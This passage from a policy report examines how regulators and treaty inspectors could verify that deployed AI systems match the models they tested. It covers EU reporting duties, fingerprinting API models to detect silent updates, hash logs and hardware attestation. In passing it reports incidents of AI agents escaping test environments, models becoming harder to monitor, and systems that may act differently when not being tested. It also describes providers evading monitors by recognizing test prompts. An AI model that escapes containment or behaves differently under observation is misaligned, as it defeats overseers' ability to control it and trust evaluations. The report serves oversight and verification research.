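Asking the company is useful because the Commission can fine it for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Extracted prompts could reveal a large discrepancy but could not prove that a single line is missing. Documents about the approval process would have helped little with Grok's July 2025 fault, which came from code outside the prompt file. None of these checks lets the AI Office observe what the company's servers send to the model.

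### What signatories must report about filters

The Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) lists filtering inputs and outputs as one example of a safety measure, alongside cleaning training data, training the model to refuse and restricting who can use it. Signatories can choose among these measures if the combination is appropriate and withstands attempts to defeat it. The Code therefore does not require a safeguard in any particular layer, and neither does the EU's ban on intimate images.

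If a signatory uses filters, its report must describe them, explain why they are adequate and state their limitations. The report must also compare the systemic risks with safeguards in place to those with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. Anthropic's paired results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could support such a comparison. The two products would probably count as versions of one model under the Code, because its definition includes versions with different safeguards. The report must describe how those safeguards differ.

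Signatories must hand over their system prompts but only have to describe their filters. The AI Office can request a more detailed description of the filters, and signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years after release. The Code sets no maximum error rate and does not expressly require thresholds or a log of filter changes.

### Which changes require a new report

A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for calling the risks acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, with a log of how and why the report changed.

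The table applies these rules to changes like those in the earlier cases. The first two rows use the Code's own examples, and the rest are inferences.

| Change | New report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Further training that materially alters the model's capabilities or tendencies | Yes, before release | The Code names this case |
| New tools or more computing power per answer, with a material effect | Yes, before release | The Code names this case |
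| Removing a cybersecurity filter | Probably, before release | The justification for release is likely to depend on it |
| Making that filter stricter | Probably not at once | The risk should fall |
| Deleting a prompt line against helping with biological weapons | Only if the justification depends on it | Training or a filter may still block the help |
| Deleting a prompt line on political neutrality | Probably not | The effect would have to amount to a systemic risk |
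| An unauthorized prompt edit | Only if the effect is material, and only afterwards | The company can't report in advance what it doesn't know about |

The signatory is the first to judge what is material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so under these rules it might have concluded that it needed no new report, even though the update changed the weights. However, a signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. The AI Office could check whether that list includes the removal of particular filters or prompt lines.

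For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

Prompts can easily change between reports. The Future of Life Institute listed one update to Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4 in the summer of 2025 and three by November. Chan's requirement that submitted prompts match those in use is therefore hard to reconcile with the update rules, which do not clearly require a signatory to report a minor edit. Some researchers have proposed stricter rules for when a change must be disclosed.

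Signatories have separate duties after a serious incident. For example, they must send an initial report within 15 days of learning that their model was involved in serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Their later analysis of causes must include the inputs that contributed to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. If an episode like Grok's antisemitic posts qualified as a serious incident, the AI Office should eventually receive the prompt lines that caused it.

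### What outside evaluators can see

Under the EU Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators must get adequate access and information, which can include the system prompt, the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days to test for most risks.

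After releasing a model, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not train models on the evaluators' test questions without permission, which partly solves the problem of keeping those questions secret. It also may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

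The version with the fewest safeguards may be a "helpful-only" model, trained to assist with almost any request. Its weights differ from those of the public product, so testing it shows what the model could do for an attacker but not whether the public model has learned to refuse. Evaluators need to test the public model by itself to find that out. The Code recommends varying prompts and safeguards as one way to make evaluations more reliable, but it does not specifically require this test.

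### Who has signed and who publishes prompts

The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are following it to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Arab48, the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

Signing the Code has not led all signatories to publish their system prompts. In March 2026, Chan found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind still published none, and that Anthropic's published prompts still did not cover its API, though he suggests the API may not add one. Chan also lists xAI, whose public prompts now cover only older models.

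OpenAI and Anthropic also publish specifications, but readers cannot always tell how a developer uses such a document in training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) noted that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention Constitutional AI, the company's method of training a model with written principles. The card instead emphasized feedback from people and other models. A Model Report should make this clearer, because it must also describe the training method.

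### What the Commission has requested

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

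The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, perhaps because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, posted about them that weekend.

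Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, independent evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under the Act.

On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A spokesperson cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) said the questions covered the number of incidents, their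 effects in the EU, the companies' changes to their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

No request for system prompts or filter settings appears in these accounts. Answers to the questions about safety practices could well include information about filters, and the extra questions in August may have touched on prompts or filters. Signatories may also have already supplied their prompts in Model Reports, which would make a separate request unnecessary.

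The Commission's authority over the incidents is in dispute. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

Checking the companies' answers will require access to the models and enough staff. Before its powers began, the Commission depended on companies to offer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. OpenAI had offered access to one of its cybersecurity models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos. By September 2026, the Commission was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026).

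Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The AI Office must also rely on the provider's own account of the system prompt, unless it can compare the submitted text with what the model receives.

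## Whether outsiders can tell that the tested system is the one in use

Outsiders can learn about a product from a test result only if the tested system is the one answering users. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for a public chain of custody connecting the model name an API returns, the snapshot the company tested and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. Their study, published in August, covers nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host other companies' models. None of the nine had a complete chain.

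### What providers let outsiders check

The nine providers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater answered 29 questions about disclosure, such as whether customers can fix an exact version and whether the changelog describes changes in behavior. The evidence came from public documents, archived web pages, terms of service and ordinary API replies. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37.

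| What outsiders can find or do | Providers |
|---|---|
| See a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Read numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Fix an exact snapshot by a documented method | 5 of 9 |
| Look up which snapshot a general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| Read release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| Find the exact tested snapshot named in a safety report | 1 of 9, partially |
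| Link an API reply to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Learn which snapshot the chatbot is running | 0 of the 7 with a comparable chatbot |

Most of these companies publish serious tests. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which of them produced the scores.

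Anthropic came closest to showing that the tested system is the one in use. Its card for Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers still have to trust that they are getting the released snapshot, because the company itself supplies the model name in an API reply.

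A provider can also change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and the model behind the name changed across ten releases in nineteen months, all recorded in DeepSeek's release notes. But an inspector who had written only "deepseek-chat" in a report could not have told later which model the report described.

Hosting companies add further differences. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so customers of the two services can get different behavior from the same GPT-5 snapshot. Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10.

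The scores are less certain than they look because a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one but did not score the companies independently. The study also contradicts itself, giving the number of providers that document behavior changes as both three and four. Because Abraham and Bucknall used only public evidence, a zero means that outsiders can't verify something, not that the company lacks internal records or has changed a model in secret. A regulator that receives confidential reports, such as the EU's AI Office, may be able to verify more.

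*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* gives the central result some support. It reviewed 13 developers and hosts and also found no full chain of custody. It reports that the behavior of deployed models varied between endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model), between languages and over time, but it could not determine the cause.

Outsiders who want to run their own tests may face a legal obstacle, because six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing uses. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for researchers who test in good faith.

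### Detecting a change from replies

Outsiders can detect some changes without any disclosure. Along with each token, some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as a fingerprint:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request a single token of output with its log probabilities.
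2. Repeat this several times, because identical requests give slightly different numbers. Other customers' requests and differences between machines both affect the calculation.
3. Send the same requests again at a later date.
4. Average the log probability of each token in each period, and compare the averages.
5. Test whether the difference is larger than the normal noise.

If n tokens appear in the replies, and token i has an average log probability of aᵢ in the first period and bᵢ in the second, the difference is:

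S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 in the first period and −0.62, −1.18 and −2.60 in the second. The gaps are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.30, so S is about 0.147. To judge whether this value is unusual, the tester pools the replies from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S, say 1,000 times. If only three splits give a value of at least 0.147, then p = 0.003, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

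To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by retraining them slightly, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The log probability method scored 0.915, a test made of algebra questions scored 0.878, and a method that compares longer replies scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the longer replies.

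They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one at xAI's 14. They flagged a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so they probably missed smaller changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

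This method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text of the reply. They look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. Such a prompt is very sensitive when the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks tokens, is close to zero. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the software picks the higher-scoring one with probability:

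1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When a model is choosing between two tokens with equal scores, each appears half the time. Suppose a small update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to 51.2%, and a tester would need thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, so a handful of replies may be enough.

The tester first tries many short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. If an unchanged model has two equally likely tokens for a prompt, its three replies will all match a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would be unreliable. If the replies are independent, all five prompts would each get three matching replies in only about one check in 1,000.

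This method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, saying that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Because the company disclosed this change, a detected change is not necessarily a silent update.

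### What an alarm can and cannot establish

Both methods can detect changes to the weights. In principle, they can also detect an edited system prompt, because the model processes the prompt before it computes its first token. But their accuracy was measured only on changes to weights, so the figures may not hold when a single sentence about voting is deleted from the prompt. Detecting such an edit also requires that the provider use the prompt on the surface the tester monitors.

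Neither method works well for filters. A separate output filter acts after the model has computed its probabilities, and it would normally let a harmless reply to "x" through. A provider could therefore loosen the filter on cyberattacks without changing the fingerprint. Inspectors would need to add requests close to the filter's threshold and record which ones it blocks.

An alarm doesn't show what changed, because new hardware or a new version of the software that runs the model can shift the probabilities too. It also doesn't show whether the provider broke a norm, since retraining can trigger an alarm whether it makes the model more neutral or less. Even without an alarm, the model in use may differ from the evaluated snapshot, because the tester may have taken the first fingerprint from something else. Inspectors would have to take the fingerprint on the same endpoint while they are testing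 the norm, and rerun the norm tests after an alarm.

Providers could also evade monitoring by recognizing the test prompts and returning old answers to them. Testers can make this harder by varying their prompts and sending them from ordinary accounts. Chauvin and colleagues think getting caught doing this would hurt a provider's reputation more than merely failing to announce an update. That risk may deter a company, but it would have less effect on a provider acting on a government's orders.

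### Compression changes the tested model

Providers often quantize a model before they deploy it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but changes its weights, even if its name and training stay the same. Of the seven hosts in the scorecard, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran its models.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested what ordinary safety checks reveal about compressed models. Versions of Qwen3.6-27B compressed to between about 5.2 and 1.1 bits per weight refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of multiple-choice questions. But an independent judge model found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions in eight languages.

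The study's firmer finding is that a model can pass short safety tests and still give biased answers to open questions. The evidence that compression increases this bias is weaker. The independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at the mildest of three compression levels and about 27% at the other two. A smaller judge, from the same model family as the one tested, gave much lower rates but a clearer rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%. These results do not establish that compression causes the bias, so Ferrara treats the increase as provisional.

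*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that evaluations should record the precision and configuration of the version tested. A label such as "4-bit" would not be precise enough. The article claims that labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14, but in *QuantiBias*, two versions labelled 4-bit actually stored 4.9 and 5.2 bits per weight, so their labels overstated compression. Inspectors should measure the deployed files rather than rely on labels.

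Inspectors should also test the compressed version when deliberate evasion is a concern. *QuantiBias* cites earlier research showing that an attacker can exploit compression to make the model a user deploys behave differently from the one the user evaluated. Testing only the uncompressed weights gives no protection against this.

### Content hashes and signed logs

A content hash is a short code calculated from a file. Even a slight change to the file will almost certainly change the code. An inspector can record the hash of the weights during a test and later compare it with the hash of the weights in use. Replicate, one of the hosts in the scorecard, already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link they found between a test and a deployed model, and cite it as evidence that the technology is practical.

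Customers can see the hash that Replicate reports, but they cannot inspect the files on its servers. They have to trust Replicate to report the hash honestly, just as they have to trust a host to report the correct model name in an API reply.

A provider could also put hashes of each new prompt, and of each filter with its threshold, into its change logs. It would sign each entry and send a copy to the inspectors. Including the hash of the previous entry would make later tampering visible:

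hₜ = H(eₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the new entry, and H is the hash function. If the provider later rewrote an old entry, every hash after it would change and no longer match the inspectors' copies. The provider could keep its prompt secret by logging only the prompt's hash, but it should add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

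A signed log prevents a provider from quietly changing its account later, but it can't ensure that the account was true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes this objection to signed receipts, which come from the party whose cheating the user wants to detect.

### What an attestation would have to cover

Attestation moves some of the trust from the provider to the chip maker. The provider runs its software in a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the provider can't extract. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, a remote user can then check that the machine is genuine and running the expected software.

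The signed statement must cover more than the weights. Each row of the table adds something that a provider could otherwise change without affecting the rest.

| Part of the system | What the attestation must cover | What it would miss otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The files in use, at the precision in use | A retrained or compressed copy |
| System prompt | All text the model receives besides the user's message, after the software has put it together | Instructions added by other code |
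| Filter | The classifier, its threshold, any word lists and the rule for flagged requests | A looser threshold, or a handover to an untested model |
| Connecting software | The program that sends every request through the other parts | A filter that runs but has no effect on the reply |
| Request and reply | Hashes of both, and a new random number from the user | A valid statement copied from another conversation |

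One signed statement for a single reply could therefore take this form:

A = Sign(H(W), H(P), H(F), H(C), H(x, r), n)

W stands for the weights, P for the assembled prompt, F for the filter and its settings, C for the connecting software, x for the request, r for the reply and n for the user's random number.

Suppose inspectors test a chatbot against the norm that it must not recommend political parties, and record the first four hashes during the test. Later they send a question from an ordinary account and request an attestation with the reply. They check the chip maker's signature, then the random number, then the request and reply, and then compare the other hashes with the ones they recorded. If only H(P) differs, the provider has changed the prompt but not the weights or the filter. The inspectors can then request the new prompt and repeat the tests that depend on it.

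The assembled prompt can include the date or a user's stored memories, so its hash, H(P), would differ between users. The attested software would need to hash the fixed text separately and show that it inserted only permitted kinds of information. If a flagged request goes to another model, as it does with Claude Fable 5, the statement must also cover that model's weights, prompt and filters.

Even a complete attestation statement would not show that the system obeys the norm. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) makes the general point that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". Evidence of compliance has to come from the original tests, and the attestation lets inspectors apply those results to the system in use.

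### Prototypes, costs and gaps

Several research teams have built parts of such a system, but none discussed here has shown all three layers working together on a large commercial model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the weights and the test. The provider loads the encrypted model into protected hardware and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the model's hash to the score, and this statement goes into a public log. When someone uses the model later, each reply comes with a statement linking it to the same model and score. The design can also attest that a compressed model came from a particular original.

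The prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 2.2 times as much as on a comparable ordinary processor. The uncompressed model cost $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models. The protected version was about 48 times as expensive and more than 100 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on GPUs with built-in protection could cost as little as five times the price of ordinary use.

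*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that extends this to the prompt. The hardware signs a hash of the weights, and a verifier compares the attested hash of the system prompt with one the prompt's owner has published. To save time, the system hashes the weights once at startup and can cover a batch of requests with one attestation.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an open-source filter and the program that enforces it inside protected hardware, so that users can verify that a reply passed through that filter while the developer keeps the rest of the agent secret. The check caught every simulated attempt to alter the filter's code, the signed statement or the reply. With this protection, responses took 34% longer on average, and the machine cost 18.5 times as much per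 hour as a small ordinary one.

The same study shows that such proof may give little assurance on its own. One of the filters caught only 54% of unsafe messages in the test data. Because the filter's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it and find ways around it. The prototype called its language models, including the safety classifier, through outside APIs, so the attestation covered the instructions for calling the classifier but not its weights. For an attestation between states, the classifier would have to run inside the protected hardware too.

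An outsider who has never examined secret weights or filters learns little from their hashes. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes running automated checks on secret material inside protected hardware and attaching the verdicts to the material's hash. A developer could still run many checks and publish only the favorable verdicts, so Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the results prescribe the checks. An agreement could do this by naming the norm tests in advance and requiring the developer to report every result.

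All these methods also require trust in hardware companies. Song lists the chip maker's keys and internal software among the possible points of failure. Imamura's security analysis excludes physical attacks, but they could be important between states because the provider has physical access to the machines. A government might also reject a signature whose key belongs to a company in a rival country. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the process on hardware from several makers so that each party can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the secret model or test questions.

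Some alternatives don't need special hardware. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact fingerprint of the calculations inside the model, which a checker can compare with a rerun. In the paper's experiments, this method detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Song points out that a checker needs the weights and the full prompt to use methods like this. Ordinary customers have neither, but inspectors with access to the provider's premises might have both.

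Song's own system produces a mathematical proof that a reply came from committed weights and a committed hidden prompt, without revealing either. It checks a random sample of the calculations. If a share s of the calculations is wrong, a check of k independent samples finds at least one error with probability:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With 20 samples, the chance of detection is over 99.9% when half the calculations are wrong but only about 18% when 1% are. By default, the system guarantees detection only when at least half are wrong, which suits its main purpose of catching providers that substitute a cheaper model. Detecting a changed system prompt doesn't depend on this sampling, because the proof checks the committed prompt directly. The first version doesn't cover external classifiers, so it would not establish which filter ran. Producing a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only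 0.6 billion weights. The work is new and comes from a single independent researcher.

### When a change should trigger disclosure

Rules that require providers to report "material" changes, such as the EU's Code of Practice, leave much of the judgment to the provider. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific, though their thresholds are only illustrative.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
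|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the search system, the available tools or the routing between models | Record and disclose the change within a fixed time |

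Under these rules, xAI would have had to disclose its February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, whatever its measured effect, because the edit changed a component. The GPT-4o update that made the model flattering came from new weights, so disclosure would have depended on whether the test prompts brought out the flattery.

Compression might not set off any of the three triggers. The proposal treats it as a change to the model rather than to the surrounding components, so the component-change trigger may not apply. Ferrara's results suggest that refusal rates may stay the same, so compression might not set off the capability trigger either. The drift trigger could detect it only if the test included open-ended questions. The simplest fix would be to count any change to the deployed weights or their precision as a component change.

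Providers may also tune their models to the test set. If a provider knows which 500 prompts measure drift, it can keep the model's answers to them steady while its other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests and giving trusted outsiders questions that providers have not seen, though they expect this to reduce the problem rather than eliminate it.

The component trigger doesn't require a test set, but it relies on the provider to report its changes. Outside monitoring can partly check those reports. If a model's fingerprint shifts on Tuesday and the provider's log shows no change that week, inspectors can ask about a specific date and endpoint. The cause may be innocent, such as new hardware, in which case the provider's maintenance records should show it.

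## Which layer an agreement between states should name and inspect

Even if inspectors can show that a system has not changed since they tested it, an agreement still has to specify what the test must show and which layer must pass it. States could write such a clause in at least four ways. The versions below use the norm against recommending political parties, with an invented limit of 1% of test requests:

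- a result clause, under which the public chatbot must stay within the limit by whatever means the provider chooses;
- a training clause, under which the model must stay within the limit without the provider's system prompt or filters;
- a measures clause, under which the provider must train the model for neutrality, put an instruction about it in every system prompt, run an output filter and report changes to any of these;
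- a norm-by-norm clause, under which the public chatbot must stay within the limit and an annex names, for each norm, a layer that must also meet a standard of its own.

### Arguments for and against each clause

A result clause covers what voters receive, and inspectors can check it by putting questions to the product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls this black-box access and argues that every auditor should have at least this much. This access keeps the provider's code and data secret, and the same test still works after the provider changes its training methods.

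However, the test doesn't show how easily compliance could disappear. A chatbot that is neutral only because of one line in its prompt gets the same score as one whose neutrality is in its weights. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests can't establish a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a dishonest provider might recognize inspectors and deceive them, and that testing public products would miss systems run in private, such as those used for a large disinformation operation.

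The best reason for a clause on training is that trained behavior stays with the weights, even if a foreign host runs them or a thief takes them. Inspectors can also tie their results to one fixed file of weights.

But people rarely use a model without a system prompt or filter. A provider could pass an inspection with neutral weights and then write a system prompt that favors one party, which a clause about training would not prohibit. Inspecting the model is also difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that current evaluations cannot assess a model's propensities and are unlikely to work against a state that wants to deceive. That seems too pessimistic for a norm about visible answers, because inspectors can question a model repeatedly and count how often it recommends a party. However, these tests don't show that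 the model behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested.

A measures clause gives the public several protections, so a fault in one layer doesn't necessarily cause a violation. Inspectors also know from it when to repeat their tests. Its main weakness is that a provider could formally comply by using an instruction that its model doesn't follow and a filter that catches little. The clause would also leave out other parts of the product that affect behavior, such as search and tools.

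A clause that names a layer for each norm can match the layer to what that norm requires. A rule against help with biological weapons should still hold if someone steals the model, while a rule about election information may have to differ between countries and change before a vote. But governments have to agree on the annex, and some would argue for the layer they could change most quietly. A government that wanted to steer its domestic chatbots, for example, might insist that neutrality belongs only in the system prompt.

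The norm-by-norm clause still seems the best of the four, as long as the result remains binding at every layer. The annex should add a requirement for one layer without excusing violations in another. A provider that adds a partisan system prompt to a model with neutral weights would then be in breach.

### A worked example

The violation rates in this example are invented. Without a system prompt or filter, a model recommends a party in 20% of test requests. The system prompt cuts this to 5%. An output filter then catches 95% of the remaining violations, so the finished product breaks the norm in 5% × 0.05 = 0.25% of requests.

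To include the effect of training, suppose also that the same model without neutrality training would break the norm in 60% of requests, and that the prompt would still prevent three quarters of these violations. The prompt would probably prevent a smaller share, because its effect depends on training.

The last column of the table is 1 − (1 − v)⁵⁹, where v is the rate in the middle column.

| Configuration | Requests that break the norm | Chance of at least one breach in 59 requests |
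|---|---|---|
| All layers in place | 0.25% | 14% |
| Filter removed | 5% | 95% |
| System prompt removed | 1% | 45% |
| Neutrality training removed | 0.75% | 36% |
| System prompt and filter both removed | 20% | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors would need 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing a breach with the filter off, and about 1,200 with it on. If they sent only 59 with the filter on, they would see no breach about six times out of seven.

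The product complies with the result clause, since 0.25% is below the 1% limit. It would still comply if the provider abandoned neutrality training. The model alone breaks the norm in 20% of requests, so it fails the training clause badly.

Inspectors need 299 clean results to support, at 95% confidence, a claim that the model alone fails in under 1% of requests. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 299 clean results would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The model in the example would almost certainly fail within the first few dozen requests.

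The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The inspectors draw their requests independently from a defined set of realistic questions.
- They recognize every breach.
- The provider changes nothing during the test and treats inspectors like other users.
- The filter catches the same 95% of violations with and without the system prompt.

The filter assumption is the most doubtful, because recommendations that get past the prompt may be subtler than the rest and harder for the filter to catch. The true rate for the finished product could therefore be higher than 0.25%.

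An agreement also has to specify who must prove what. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the agreement presumes that a model exceeds the limit until tests show otherwise, the provider needs all 299 requests to produce no breach. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass only about 74% of the time. If the agreement presumes compliance, inspectors need at least seven breaches in 299 requests to show that the rate is above 1% with the same 5% risk of error. With one to six breaches, neither side could prove its case.

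### Theft, national differences and emergencies

Anyone who stole the weights in the example would immediately have a model that breaks the norm in 20% of requests, and could then train it to do so more often. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that small changes to a model take relatively little computing power, and they consider such changes nearly impossible to govern fully once copies of the weights have spread widely. A training clause therefore protects against someone who runs a copy unchanged, but much less against someone determined to change it.

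For the most dangerous capabilities, an agreement would also have to protect the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them in the data center where the developer trained the model, or in a few others. The security would have to withstand the state that runs the data center as well as outside thieves. Scher and Thiergart estimate that achieving this level of security would take one to five years.

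Openly released weights can't be protected in this way, so inspectors would have to test them before release, both as they are and after attempts to retrain them. Developers may eventually be able to make models that resist retraining, but Harack and colleagues note that this would also prevent inspectors from retraining a model slightly, as they often do to bring out any hidden abilities, and prevent users from repairing its safety faults.

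Norms that differ between countries are better placed in the system prompt and output filters, which a provider can switch by country while using the same weights everywhere. Training one country's political rules into the weights would carry them abroad, as happened with DeepSeek's R1. An agreement should therefore require training only for norms that all its members accept.

States can still verify rules that differ between countries. Harack and colleagues say states could check rules that depend on where a model runs and who uses it. This requires more testing, because each national version needs its own tests.

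In an emergency, a provider must be able to change a safeguard before inspectors approve it. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce flattery, and a requirement for prior approval would have delayed the edit. An agreement could let providers tighten a safeguard immediately and report it within 24 hours, but require notice before they loosen one.

It will not always be clear whether a change tightens or loosens the rules. An instruction to avoid partisan claims might also stop a chatbot from reporting accurate criticism of a government. Emergency changes should therefore expire after a few weeks unless inspectors have repeated the relevant tests.

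Reporting violations quickly also helps assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest an approach in which a government that fails to report a company's violation on its territory may itself come under suspicion.

The agreement's technical limits will need revision too. Harack and colleagues recommend provisions for quickly changing limits on model size, because technical progress can make those limits obsolete. The same reasoning applies to a filter's maximum error rate, so such limits belong in an annex that governments can amend without renegotiating the whole treaty.

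### What the verification proposals cover

Published proposals for verifying international AI agreements deal mainly with computing power and training, but the three most detailed also include ideas that apply to behavior norms.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), organize their report around three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not performing a large training run, and making sure that model evaluations are authentic. They also propose that states agree on specifications for how models behave, such as refusing to help violate international treaties or refusing to carry out a military first strike.

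To check that a developer has trained a model on the agreed specification, inspectors would repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take "1–100? years" to develop. They think it may be feasible within a few years for current models but extremely difficult for much more capable ones. They estimate that classifiers that check how a model is used would take one to two years.

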